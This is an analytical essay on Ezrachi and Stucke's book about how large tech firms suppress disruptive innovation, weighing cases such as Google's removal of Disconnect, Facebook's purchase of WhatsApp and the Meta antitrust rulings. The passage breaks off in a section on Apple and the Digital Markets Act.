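# Ezrachi and Stucke's "How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation"

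## What the book argues

*How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation—and How to Strike Back* is a 2022 book by two professors of competition law, Ariel Ezrachi of the University of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, limits what powerful firms may do to their rivals and customers. Ezrachi and Stucke argue that Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, which they call Tech Barons, spend heavily on new technology but use their control of digital markets to suppress inventions that threaten their profits. They also argue that much of the technology these companies promote instead works against its users.

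### From a Commission study to a book

The project began in late 2017, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked Ezrachi and Stucke to research innovation in the digital economy. They had already written about risks such as colluding pricing algorithms, but they recall in *Toxic Innovation in the Digital Economy* (2022) that they were optimistic about innovation. They finished the manuscript in July 2018, and the Commission published it in 2020 as *Digitalisation and its impact on innovation*.

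The study is cautious. Economists have long disagreed about whether market power helps innovation. One view, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, is that a powerful firm has good reason to invest because it can keep the rewards of its inventions. The opposing view, associated with Kenneth Arrow, is that a firm safe from competitors has little reason to innovate. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors proposed an inverted U, in which more competition first raises the rate of innovation and then, past some point, lowers it. Ezrachi and Stucke concluded that the effect on innovation cannot be judged from market concentration alone. They sorted innovation into positive (raises overall welfare), negative (lowers it) and mixed (can do either, depending on use). They warned that heavy intervention could discourage good inventions, but added that doing nothing also amounts to picking winners, and they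 cautioned policymakers against "anyone peddling a simple recipe".

The book keeps the study's framework but states its diagnosis much less cautiously. "Negative" innovation becomes "toxic", and Ezrachi and Stucke, in their summary, call relying on the Tech Barons for breakthroughs "a terrible bet". They still say that there is no simple fix and that the shift towards harmful innovation is gradual and partial. The support they describe for the diagnosis comes largely from patents, the firms' own research and conversations with market participants. This material can show what companies want to do, but it is much weaker evidence of how much good innovation was lost.

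### The authors' terms

Ezrachi and Stucke use "ecosystem" to mean a set of linked platforms, devices and services whose rules one firm controls. In an interview with the Canadian outlet The Hub, Stucke contrasted TikTok, a single popular platform, with Facebook, which controls several interlinked ones.

The book's argument depends on the concept of a value chain. In *Innovation Misunderstood*, Stucke and Ezrachi (2023) define it as the prevailing business model, the activities it requires, the profits they yield and the way firms share those profits. Facebook's value chain is based on behavioural advertising. The company gathers data about people's behaviour, predicts which advertisements will influence them and sells advertisers the chance to reach them. In 2022, advertising accounted for $113.6 billion of Meta's $116.6 billion in revenue.

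A sustaining innovation strengthens an existing value chain. Stucke's example is Google's move from typed to spoken search, where the technology changes but search advertising still pays for it. A disruptive innovation threatens that chain, and a Tech Pirate is an innovator who brings one to market.

Ezrachi and Stucke use "disruptive" more broadly than Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor who made it a business term. Christensen's disruptors enter at the bottom of a market, or in a new one, with a low-margin product that the established firms' customers do not want. Makers of mainframe computers, for instance, had no use for smaller disk drives. Well-run companies pass over such products for sound commercial reasons, until the products improve and take their customers. For Ezrachi and Stucke, a high-margin product can also be disruptive if it threatens the incumbent's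 value chain or people perceive it to. Unlike Christensen's incumbents, who decline to chase the threat, the Tech Barons spot it early and act.

If "disruptive" is defined this widely, as "threatening to the firm's profits", then the claim that profit-seeking firms resist disruption is nearly true by definition. The claim also leaves open whether the public loses anything, since a product could reduce Facebook's revenue and still be bad for users. In the 2023 article, Ezrachi and Stucke treat value as a separate question. But in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Beware of Toxic Innovation*, an essay summarising the book, they describe Tech Pirates as companies whose disruptive technologies "add significant value", which assumes that the disruption is valuable.

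### Steering supply and demand

A company that controls an ecosystem through an operating system, an app store or a large social network can spot rivals early by watching which new products people adopt. Ezrachi and Stucke call this the nowcasting radar, and argue in *The Darker Sides of Digital Platform Innovation* that it reveals threats well before governments notice them. Their standard example is Facebook's purchase of Onavo, a data-security firm whose software tracked smartphone activity.

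The firm can then reduce the supply of disruptive innovation. It may refuse a newcomer access to its ecosystem or reduce interoperability, so that the newcomer's product works less well with its own. It may also copy the product, so that the newcomer never reaches the scale it needs, or buy the company. Would-be founders who expect this treatment have less reason to build something that threatens the firm, and whole areas of business may become "kill zones" that start-ups and investors avoid.

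On the demand side, Ezrachi and Stucke use the scholar Everett Rogers's five-stage account of how people adopt a technology. A person learns that it exists, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, starts using it, and later confirms or reverses the decision. A platform can ease or obstruct each stage. It can leave a product out of search results, display bad reviews prominently, make its own product the default, add steps to an installation, or degrade a competing product so that users blame the competitor. Some of these tactics rely on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make.

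The book's best evidence that such seemingly trivial obstacles matter is a case about Microsoft's media player. The EU's General Court accepted in 2007 that people who find a player already installed are generally less inclined to use a different one, even though nobody disputed that Windows users could download another, often for free, and set it as their default.

### Disconnect and the ad blockers

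Ezrachi and Stucke return to the privacy app Disconnect throughout their work. Its maker, a San Francisco start-up also called Disconnect, sold software that blocked the hidden connections advertising and analytics companies use to follow people online. The mobile version worked inside other apps as well as in the browser. According to the complaint that Disconnect (2015) later filed with the European Commission, the app took more than a year and $300,000 to develop, and it blocked roughly 3,000 tracking services and about 2,000 sites suspected of spreading malware.

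Disconnect released the app quietly in Google's Play Store on 20 August 2014. Google removed it six days later, citing a clause in its developer agreement against products that interfere with third parties' services. Disconnect merged two of its block lists, rewrote the product description and resubmitted the app on 7 September. More than 20,000 people installed the second version before Google removed it after barely 20 hours. Google warned that Disconnect would lose its developer account for repeated violations. The company never submitted its next, broader product.

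The case fits some of the steps Ezrachi and Stucke describe better than others. It shows no sign of a nowcasting radar, since Google twice issued the app the keys it needed and acted only after release. The refusal of access and the friction that followed are both clear. Android users could still install the app from Disconnect's website (sideloading), but they had to hear of it without the store's search function, find a setting whose location varied from phone to phone, accept a warning that their data would be more vulnerable, and then locate the downloaded file. Disconnect also lost automatic updates, crash reports and Google's payment system for the app. Disconnect called the warnings menacing. A warning about software from unknown sources has an obvious security purpose, but Disconnect fairly replied that the setting stayed on afterwards and left the phone open to software that really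 was dangerous.

A Google spokesman said in a Reuters story carried by NDTV that the company's policies had long prohibited apps that alter other apps' functions or remove "their way of making money", and that it applied them uniformly. Zhao of Voxel, an outside developer, defended the rule to AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, asking what would happen when Disconnect mistook a critical service for an invasive advertising network. The worry was reasonable, as Disconnect itself had left Google Analytics off its mobile block list because blocking it broke too many web pages. In the Commission study, Ezrachi and Stucke attribute further reasons to Google, including that the app changed users' settings without consent, but they give only Disconnect's version in their summary of *How Big-Tech Barons Smash Innovation* for the Next Big Idea Club.

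Disconnect denied that Google applied the rule uniformly. Google still distributed Disconnect's extension for desktop Chrome, although the extension blocked the same kind of trackers and the contract terms were nearly identical. Google also let Ghostery, a competitor, keep its tracker-blocking browser in the Play Store. Disconnect's explanation was that desktop users could easily leave Chrome, whereas Android users had no alternative. EFF, an American digital-rights group, concluded that Google cared more about third parties' income from tracking than about users' privacy.

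Apple, which earns most of its money from devices, accepted the mobile app, and it became the top-grossing utility in Apple's store. This is what one would expect if the value chain drives such decisions, although one app cannot rule out that Google's stated reason was its real one. The two explanations overlap in any case, because a rule that protects other apps' advertising income also protects Google, which sells many of the advertisements.

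In June 2015 Disconnect filed an EU antitrust complaint accusing Google of bundling weaker privacy features into its own products and discriminating against a rival. In *We filed an EU antitrust Complaint against Google*, it asked for "equal treatment". Fortune (2015) wrote that the outcome could determine whether Google and Apple had to distribute more privacy tools. Google called the complaint groundless. The Intercept (2015) reported that Kennish, a founder who had since left Disconnect, did not support the case, and that the Commission was still assessing it. Ezrachi and Stucke's study, finished three years later, mentions no ruling and relies for its details of the episode on the complaint, which presents only Disconnect's side.

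Survey data on what smartphone users knew about ad blocking further support the demand argument. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a 2017 survey in which 68 per cent of American ad-blocker users blocked advertisements on laptops and only 22 per cent on smartphones. More than six in ten people who had never blocked advertisements on a phone did not know that they could. Google had removed several blocking apps from the Play Store in 2013, and Chrome for Android accepted no blocking extensions, so users who wanted to block advertisements had to install another browser, such as Firefox. Thirty-five per cent of the smartphone owners surveyed used their default browser and had never considered adding another. After Apple allowed blockers in Safari in 2015, many iPhone owners installed them. In 2018 Google began using Chrome to filter certain annoying advertisements on sites that repeatedly broke an industry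 coalition's standards.

This is decent evidence that friction suppressed a product people wanted. The value-chain explanation does not easily account for Apple's own delay until 2015, since Apple had far less advertising revenue to protect. Ad blocking also deprives websites and free apps of income that pays for them.

### Toxic innovation

Ezrachi and Stucke argue that if suppression works, the mix of innovation changes. Firms keep inventing, but fewer inventions challenge a value chain, more reinforce one, and a growing share extracts or destroys value. A tool that finds the highest price each buyer will pay extracts value by moving money from buyer to seller. A news feed that holds people's attention by making them miserable destroys value, because the owner profits while overall well-being falls.

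In the book's account, a firm's incentives change once users cannot easily leave. It can keep them without pleasing them, so its research serves whoever pays, which in an ecosystem funded by advertising means advertisers. Ezrachi and Stucke describe behavioural advertising as moving from predicting people's desires to manipulating their behaviour and feelings. As evidence they cite patents and inventions for scanning private communications, and "sniffer" algorithms that listen to background conversations. They also cite Facebook-sponsored research that in 2021 decoded speech from the brain activity of a paralysed man. They accept that the technique could greatly help such patients, but predict that a company with Facebook's business model would use it for exploitation.

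Companies patent many things they never build, and the brain-decoding example is a forecast. Disconnect's complaint contains a more concrete possible example of toxic innovation. Google let Android users opt out of "interest-based" advertisements, but according to Disconnect, this changed the advertisements they saw without stopping the tracking. Whether the opt-out was toxic or merely weak depends on what users would have had without it.

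Stucke told The Hub that if regulators broke up Facebook, TikTok would have similar incentives. If so, the advertising model may cause much of the harm that the book attributes to market power, and more competitors with the same model would not necessarily help.

### What two of the figures can show

Ezrachi and Stucke calculate on Oxford Law Blogs that Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft spent more than $451.6 billion on research and development over eleven years. They leave out Amazon, which does not report this spending separately. They note that the total exceeds the 2020 gross domestic product of over 160 countries. This comparison makes the spending look larger than it is, because it sets eleven years of spending against one year of output. The four firms together spent an average of about $41 billion a year.

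Ezrachi and Stucke are right that total research spending cannot show that the firms produce the innovation the public needs, because a dollar counts the same whether it bought a safer phone or a better way to keep people scrolling. The total cannot show that the firms fail to produce it, either. For that claim, Ezrachi and Stucke rely on interviews with economists, who judged the firms' innovations to be mainly sustaining. The two also admit that nobody can say what technology would look like today in a more open market. A better test would classify projects or patents by whether they threaten the firm's own revenue, and compare the results with those of less powerful companies.

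The second figure is more important to the argument about toxicity. Facebook's average revenue per user in the United States and Canada rose from roughly $3.20 in the last quarter of 2011 to over $53 in the last quarter of 2020. Stucke considers it highly unlikely that anyone's experience of Facebook became 16 times better, and infers that the company is extracting value.

The inference does not follow from the revenue growth. Facebook charges users no fee and gets almost all its money from advertisers. Revenue per user is roughly the number of ads each person sees multiplied by the average price of an ad, so a fourfold rise in both would produce the sixteenfold growth. Prices can rise because advertisers move their budgets from television, because targeting improves, or because advertisers have few alternatives. A user's gain is the value of the service to that person, less the nuisance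 of the ads, the loss of privacy and any harm to well-being, and it could rise or fall while revenue grew sixteenfold. Stucke's reading would be stronger if the growth came mostly from heavier advertising or more intrusive data collection, but the revenue figure does not separate those from the other causes.

The leaked internal research on teenage users that Stucke mentions in the same interview is more direct evidence about harm, but it covers only one group of users. Economists could also pay people to give up Facebook for a month and repeat this over several years to see whether the price they demand rises or falls. Randomised trials could compare the well-being of people who deactivate their accounts with that of people who keep them. To link any loss to market power, researchers would still need to find out whether advertising and data collection increased when a competitor disappeared.

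## Facebook, WhatsApp and the evidence on kill zones

When Facebook bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, a possible competitor disappeared, and data collection later increased. WhatsApp had carried no advertisements and gathered little information about its users. In August 2016 Facebook changed WhatsApp's terms, linked users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts and began using the data across its products, for instance to suggest new friends. Ezrachi and Stucke regard WhatsApp as a Tech Pirate that a Tech Baron absorbed. The purchase became part of two large lawsuits, both of which Meta has so far won, although neither court decided whether the purchase harmed the public.

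### Onavo, WhatsApp and the platform

WhatsApp began in 2009 as a texting app, but Facebook's managers came to see it as a rival. In April 2012 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that messaging apps were "using messages as a springboard to build more general mobile social networks". That October a director of business growth thought this might be "the biggest threat we've ever faced as a company", and a colleague wrote that "we're all terrified". In February 2013 the board heard that messaging services were building profiles, news feeds and gaming platforms. Stucke and Ezrachi take this evidence from the complaints that a group of states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer agency, later filed against Facebook.

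Facebook bought Onavo, the maker of the phone-tracking software, in October 2013 for an undisclosed price. Facebook staff compiled Onavo's data into "Early Bird" reports on fast-growing apps. According to the states, these data played a significant part in the decision to buy WhatsApp, and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, called Onavo the "gift that keeps on giving". Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that the nowcasting radar was central to identifying WhatsApp as a threat. The dates suggest a smaller role, since Facebook's managers had been worried about WhatsApp for a year before the company bought Onavo. The data may have mattered more for deciding when to buy WhatsApp and how much to pay.

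By February 2014, WhatsApp had more than 450 million monthly users and was adding a million a day. Facebook bought it for about $19 billion. An internal document called the deal a "land grab" that stopped perhaps the only company that could have become the next Facebook on mobile phones. The FTC alleged that Facebook then confined WhatsApp to messaging.

These quotations are strong evidence of motive, even though opposing lawyers picked them, but weaker evidence that an invention was lost. Facebook's managers feared that WhatsApp would build a social network, but their fear does not show that it would have built one or that people would have used it. The loss of privacy is easier to show, because anyone can compare WhatsApp's terms before and after 2016.

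Facebook also controlled access to its own network. Its Platform was a set of software tools that let outside apps exchange information with Facebook. One of them, Find Friends, showed people which of their Facebook friends used the same app. Facebook at first welcomed competing apps, but by 2012 an executive wrote that the developers of many apps wanted to "siphon off our users to competitive services". The D.C. Circuit's *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), the appeal ruling in the states' lawsuit, quotes two rules that Facebook adopted around this time. From July 2011, apps that ran inside Facebook could not link to or promote apps on a competing social platform. From 2013, developers needed Facebook's permission to use Platform to promote, or export user data to, a product that replicated a core Facebook product.

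Facebook cut off access for Vine, a video-sharing app that Twitter had bought in 2012, after deciding that Vine copied its news feed. Vine's users could no longer readily find their Facebook friends there, and the app closed a few years later. Apps that lost access were also left with broken features. Amazon, which bought advertising from Facebook, received preferential access.

### New York v. Meta

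Forty-six states, the District of Columbia and Guam sued Facebook on 9 December 2020, the same day as the FTC. They accused it of a "buy-or-bury" strategy and asked the court to undo its purchase of WhatsApp and its 2012 purchase of Instagram, a photo-sharing app. They also challenged the two Platform rules. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in 2021, before the states could demand documents or question witnesses, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in April 2023. Both courts assumed for the sake of argument that the states' factual allegations were true.

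The states lost their challenge to the acquisitions because they had waited too long. Under a doctrine called laches, American courts can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. The judges used the four-year time limit for antitrust damages claims as a guide. The states had waited eight years after the Instagram deal and six after WhatsApp, although both purchases were public and the FTC had examined them at the time. Meanwhile, Facebook had built its business around the two apps, and separating them would be costly. The states replied that governments should not face the deadline that applies to private plaintiffs. But *Old, Not Odd*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, explains that state attorneys general who seek such injunctions rely on the same legal right as any person or company.

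Facebook had been developing its own photo-sharing product, Facebook Camera. According to the states, it scaled back the work because it was buying Instagram, then ended it in 2014. The states offered this as an example of harm to competition, while the judges cited it as an example of how hard the merger would be to reverse. The clearest example in the case of an acquisition killing a product involves one of the buyer's own products.

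The challenge to the Platform rules failed for other reasons. The judges read the 2011 rule as covering only apps inside Facebook and leaving developers free to build for other networks. The states had not said what share of developers the rule discouraged, or how much Facebook's competitors needed apps that connected several networks. The judges treated the 2013 rule as a refusal to help competitors, which American law rarely forbids, even when the company is a monopolist. They added that courts are poorly suited to running companies, that many practices seem anticompetitive at first but turn out not to be, and that "the market often corrects even those that are anti-competitive".

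The states had named seven potential rivals that Facebook banned under the 2013 rule. The judges called them "a drop in the bucket" compared with the 10 million apps and websites that had connected to Facebook by May 2013. They also found the lawsuit "odd", because it concerned an industry with "rapid growth and innovation with no end in sight".

### What a count of apps misses

*Innovation Misunderstood* replies to this ruling. Stucke and Ezrachi argue that Facebook had good reason to admit millions of apps, because most of them supported its value chain. Many sent it personal data. Health apps alone reported about a billion user actions a day. Facebook shut out the few apps that seemed to threaten it, and the loss of those apps is what matters. They ask whether IBM, which dominated computing in the 1970s, could have excused destroying Microsoft's operating system by pointing to the harmless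 programs it allowed on its machines.

This objection to counting apps succeeds. Seven apps out of 10 million is 0.00007 per cent, but if only a handful of the 10 million could ever have challenged Facebook, banning seven might remove most of the challengers. Facebook did not choose the seven at random. The bans may also have affected other developers, since anyone who relied on Platform now had a reason not to add a feature that competed with Facebook's. The states alleged this effect, but the courts dismissed the case before anyone could question developers about it under oath.

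However, the count did not decide the case. The D.C. Circuit used it to explain why an injunction would be pointless, and also noted that Facebook had dropped the rule in 2018 and that the banned companies had closed or changed their business. Even if the judges had accepted everything Stucke and Ezrachi say about disruptive innovation, the states would still have lost because they sued too late and because of the law on refusing to deal. Stucke and Ezrachi attack that law, arguing that degrading a rival's service is worse than declining to serve it. The judges said the Supreme Court had already treated slow or poor service as a form of refusal, which is a fair reading of precedent even if the precedent is bad policy.

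The reply also does not show that the excluded apps were valuable. Stucke and Ezrachi object that nobody knows what the millions of admitted apps were worth, but the same is true of the seven excluded ones. They write that losing one Tech Pirate "can be" worse than losing access to a million sustaining apps, which is true but does not establish how often this happens. Vine is a difficult example for them because its owner was a social network with users and money, and Vine could have failed for other reasons.

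### FTC v. Meta

The FTC's case went to trial in the spring of 2025, again before Boasberg, and the trial lasted more than six weeks. In November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The statute lets the FTC seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg therefore required the FTC to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of whether it had held one in 2012 or 2014.

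A company can only monopolize a particular market, so most of the ruling concerns which apps compete with each other. The FTC proposed a market for "personal social networking", in which people keep up with friends and family, consisting of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. Meta wanted to include TikTok and YouTube. The usual test is whether a single owner of the products would profit by raising their price about 5 per cent. Since Facebook and Instagram are free, Boasberg asked whether their owner would profit by making them about 5 per cent worse, say by adding advertisements. If so many people would move to TikTok that the change would be unprofitable, TikTok belongs in the market.

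The apps had changed a great deal by 2025. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts, and 7 per cent on Instagram. Most of the rest went on strangers' videos chosen by an algorithm, much as on TikTok.

Boasberg gave most weight to an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List tracked the phones of 6,000 people for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Their use fell by about two-thirds. List divided each other app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time beforehand, so a ratio above 1 meant that the app took more of the freed time than its earlier share would predict. Among people paid to cut Facebook, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat. Among those paid to cut Instagram, it was 2.7 for TikTok and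 2.1 for Snapchat. The FTC had therefore included Snapchat in the market but excluded TikTok, which people treated as a closer substitute.

Boasberg accepted that the result does not settle the matter alone, because it ranks the alternatives without measuring whether they would stop Meta from making its apps 5 per cent worse. Such evidence also has a problem known as the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about wrapping material. When a monopolist has already raised its price as far as it profitably can, its customers are ready to leave for poor substitutes. The FTC raised this objection, and Boasberg rejected it.

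If the market included TikTok and YouTube, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time Americans spent on these apps, far too little for a monopoly. If it included only TikTok and the FTC's four apps, Meta's share was 54 per cent on figures from the FTC's own expert, still below what courts usually require. TikTok alone was therefore enough to defeat the case. It arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by early 2025. As it spread, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter, and a paper for Meta's board forecast that TikTok would cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

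TikTok's success counts against the stronger versions of the book's argument. Meta copied the product by adding short videos, called Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, but it still lost market share. Lack of access to Facebook's lists of friends, which hurt Vine, mattered less to TikTok because it chooses videos by viewers' interests. But TikTok, like Facebook, relies on advertising and the data behind it, whereas WhatsApp had offered a popular service that did not need to track its users. Ezrachi and Stucke say the Tech Barons will not tolerate that kind of innovation. One example of each kind of company is too few to confirm the pattern.

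The District Court found that Meta's apps had steadily improved. When Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users, those who had it spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app. Boasberg took this as proof that Meta was giving people what they wanted, but for Ezrachi and Stucke the extra time could equally be a sign of toxic innovation. Boasberg also compared the apps with their own earlier versions. He accepted that they might still be "worse than they would be if Meta faced more competition", but thought this hard to prove directly and relevant only once the FTC had established a monopoly. He did not consider WhatsApp, because both sides agreed that it lay outside the market. The ruling is therefore good evidence that Meta had serious competition in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about what the purchases of 2012 and 2014 prevented.

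The FTC appealed in 2026. It mainly argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly in 2020, when the agency sued, according to Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026). Boasberg conceded that a separate market for social networking may have existed then. If courts test for a monopoly at the time of trial, a company can benefit from every year the litigation lasts. Meta answered in August that friends' posts were now a small fraction of what its users see, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The appeal was still pending in early October, when MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) covered the agency's latest arguments.

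### Do big purchases scare off investors?

If dominant companies create kill zones, the effect should appear in what investors fund. A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, quoted in ITIF (2020), cites venture capitalists who say they avoid companies that compete with the dominant platforms. ITIF, a think tank that later backed Meta in the states' appeal, is sceptical of the kill-zone idea. Investors know what they have turned down, but the ones who spoke to the committee may not be typical.

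Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2021) begin *Kill Zone* with a good objection to the idea of kill zones, which is that the prospect of being bought should encourage innovation. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million, has a one-in-ten chance of selling itself to a platform, and is otherwise worthless. Investors break even if the expected sale price is $100 million. If platforms buy more start-ups at that price, more start-ups are worth funding. Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp showed founders how much they could gain by building something that threatens Facebook.

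Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan argue that the prospect of a sale can also lower the price. A new app needs early users who will take the trouble to switch. If those people expect a platform to buy the app and absorb its features, they can wait and get the features without switching. The app then has fewer users, so it is worth less as an independent company and the platform can buy it for less. In the example, the start-up would get no funding if the expected price were $60 million. Unlike most of the mechanisms in the book, this one doesn't require the platform to copy or exclude anyone. It fits WhatsApp poorly, since hundreds of millions of people were already using the app when Facebook bought it.

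To test the idea, they looked at nine apps that Google or Facebook had bought. Venture-capital investment in the same line of business fell by more than 40 per cent on average over the next three years, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school where they work. It rose by more than 40 per cent after purchases by other companies.

The difference is large, and the comparison with other buyers helps rule out the explanation that investment always falls after a large sale. But nine deals is a very small sample, so one or two unusual ones could change the average a lot. Google and Facebook also choose what they buy and when. If they tend to buy the leading company once a field has matured, investment might have fallen anyway. And the study measures money invested, not the number of companies founded or the quality of their products.

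Prado and Bauer, by contrast, report that purchases by large technology companies increase venture funding. Both findings could be right. Buying the leading challenger may discourage its direct competitors, while a steady run of smaller purchases may reassure investors that their companies will find a buyer. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) therefore study the net effect of acquisitions on venture funding within a business area, and how it varies with the type of buyer and the characteristics of the area.

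Even a perfect estimate of funding would not settle the argument about innovation. Funding could rise because founders are building features to sell to Google, which Ezrachi and Stucke would call sustaining innovation. It could fall because investors have stopped funding copies of existing photo apps, which would do little harm to innovation. Products that nobody began are the hardest to count. If a programmer has an idea for a social network but takes a job at a bank because of Facebook, there is no company, patent or funding round to record the lost product.

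Researchers could get better evidence by studying companies that did exist. Facebook's 2013 rule threatened apps that relied on Find Friends and mattered much less to similar apps that did not. Facebook withdrew the rule in December 2018. If the dependent apps stopped adding social features after 2013 and resumed after 2018, while the other apps kept adding them throughout, that would be good evidence of the deterrence that Stucke and Ezrachi describe.

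## The book's remedies and the antitrust reform debate

Evidence of that kind takes years to collect, and Ezrachi and Stucke want governments to act sooner. They propose three principles for judging any innovation policy, and argue that the laws proposed around 2022 would help but leave the main problem in place. The most important of these laws is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets conduct rules in advance for designated large platforms, or "gatekeepers". The EU has since enforced it against Apple, and American courts have ordered Apple and Google to loosen their control of app stores, so some of the book's predictions can now be checked.

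### Value, incentives and diversity

The first principle is value, meaning that a regulator should ask whether an innovation creates, extracts or destroys it. The second is incentives, which requires asking who designs the ecosystem and what its value chain rewards. The third is diversity. Ezrachi and Stucke argue that nobody can predict who the next disruptor will be, so society should hedge by keeping many independent innovators in business.

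Ezrachi and Stucke would apply the principles through two kinds of policy. "Optimization policies" adjust antitrust, privacy and other rules so that innovation serves society's interests. Ezrachi's examples in the interview with The Hub include telling users when they are trapped, giving them more control over their data, and stopping platforms from delisting disruptors. He would reserve break-ups for the few cases where milder measures fail. "Innovation support policies" help newcomers directly, through grants, tax breaks, basic research and investment in cities.

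If a regulator had applied the principles when Google removed Disconnect's privacy app from the Play Store, the question about incentives would have been the easiest to answer, since the app threatened Google's advertising income. But a platform may also profit from removing a truly dangerous app, so a motive can justify a closer look without settling the case.

The value question is much harder. To weigh users' privacy against free apps' lost income, the regulator would need to estimate what the privacy was worth and guess how many apps would close or start charging, with only a few days of use as evidence. Stucke concedes that judging value is "sort of tricky for a regulator". His example of a harmful innovation, cyberstalking technology, is an easy case, but most disputes will be hard to judge, like Disconnect's.

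The diversity principle is also vague about how many alternatives are enough. Android users, for example, still had Ghostery. The principle is also in tension with the first one, because if nobody can predict which innovations will succeed, officials will struggle to judge their value in advance. Regulators could instead presume that newcomers get access and make the platform prove that a particular app is harmful. The DMA does roughly this for app stores, without requiring officials to rate an app's worth.

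The support policies need the same scrutiny, because they could also help the Tech Barons. A tax break for research goes mostly to the companies that spend the most on it, which would include the Tech Barons unless lawmakers excluded them. Public research is open to everyone, so a Tech Baron can also repackage and sell the results of a government grant. Ezrachi and Stucke complain on Oxford Law Blogs that Amazon did the same with open-source software when it repackaged Elasticsearch, a smaller company's search engine, and sold it under nearly the same name.

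### Do bigger cities invent more?

Ezrachi and Stucke say the importance of cities was the book's most surprising finding for them. Stucke told The Hub that doubling a city's size generally brings "115 percent more patents", while doubling a company's size brings less than 100 per cent more. He credits the physicist Geoffrey West, whose 2017 book *Scale* compares the growth of organisms, cities and companies.

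Researchers in this field assume that patents grow in proportion to population raised to some power β. If doubling the population increases patents by 115 per cent, then 2^β = 2.15, and β is about 1.10. At that exponent, a city twice as large produces 7.5 per cent more patents per person, whereas an exponent of 1 would mean that patents per person did not vary with city size.

The published estimate is higher. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Bettencourt, West and colleagues found an exponent of 1.27 for patents across 331 American metropolitan areas. That implies 141 per cent more patents each time a city's population doubles, or about 21 per cent more per person. West usually gives a rounder figure of 15 per cent more per person, which also covers wages and other quantities. Stucke may have turned this into 115 per cent more in total, which is lower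 than the result he is citing.

The estimate depends on where a city's boundary is drawn. Patent records usually give inventors' home addresses, so a tight boundary around a large city can leave out commuters who invent in the centre. Arcaute and colleagues tested the problem in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015) by redrawing the cities of England and Wales in thousands of ways. Most of the quantities they studied grew in proportion to population. The exponents of the others changed considerably with the boundaries.

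Even a reliable exponent would not show that subsidies work. If inventive people move from small towns to Boston, patents per person rise in Boston and fall in the towns, and the country may gain nothing. Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, provides better evidence in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) by following the same inventors over time. When Kodak collapsed, the high-tech workforce of Rochester, New York, shrank by about half. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak then produced about a fifth fewer patents than similar inventors elsewhere. So clusters seem to make people more inventive. But the Rochester cluster had depended on one dominant company, which complicates the book's case for cities as the alternative to dominant companies.

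The contrast between cities and companies is also weak because a city's patents include those of its companies. When Microsoft's engineers near Seattle patent something, for example, it counts for Seattle. A patent count also doesn't show whether an invention is toxic, which is the same objection Ezrachi and Stucke raise about research budgets.

Stucke adds that business interests are less likely to capture cities, because cities benefit from diversity. Yet in 2017, 238 cities and regions bid for Amazon's second headquarters, many of them offering large subsidies. He also attributes the success of clusters to university research, a trained workforce, and people who move easily between employers, and these explanations are more useful to policymakers. The last one supports limits on noncompete agreements, which would cost the government very little.

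### The complaint about the new laws

Ezrachi and Stucke compare regulating technology companies to hunting ducks, because the hunter has to aim ahead of the bird. In their July 2022 essay, they object that most obligations in the DMA and the American bills target restraints that the companies have already used and may no longer need. They still consider the laws an improvement. But in their essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they argue that even if every bill passed, regulators won every case and some Tech Barons were broken up, this "won't necessarily end toxic innovation".

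This prediction is so guarded that it can hardly be wrong, but it rests on a more specific claim, that the laws restrict conduct without changing the value chain. Ezrachi told Oxford's law faculty that current policies "do not address the key driver". Stucke made the same point when he remarked that breaking up Facebook would leave TikTok with similar incentives. His point looks stronger now that a court has found TikTok to be one of Meta's main competitors.

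The complaint is too strong as a description of the DMA, however. The law forbids a gatekeeper to combine personal data from its different services without users' consent. Facebook did this with WhatsApp in 2016. The Digital Services Act, a companion EU law, bans platforms from profiling children to target advertisements at them. Both rules affect the value chain, although neither stops a company from making its money from advertising.

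Meta's response supports Ezrachi and Stucke's broader worry. In November 2023 it offered Europeans a choice between paying a monthly subscription and accepting tracking for personalised advertisements. The Commission decided in April 2025 that this was not a real choice and fined Meta €200 million. Meta had charged for the option that the law required it to offer, and Apple did much the same with app stores.

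### Apple and the DMA

Apple has good reason to defend its commission on app sales. Ezrachi and Stucke cite estimates that the App Store's operating margin exceeded 75 per cent in 2018 and 2019, and compare this with a gross margin of 44.2 per cent for tobacco products. Operating margin deducts more costs than gross margin does, so the comparison if anything understates the gap. However, the App Store estimate depends on how much of Apple's shared spending one assigns to the store.

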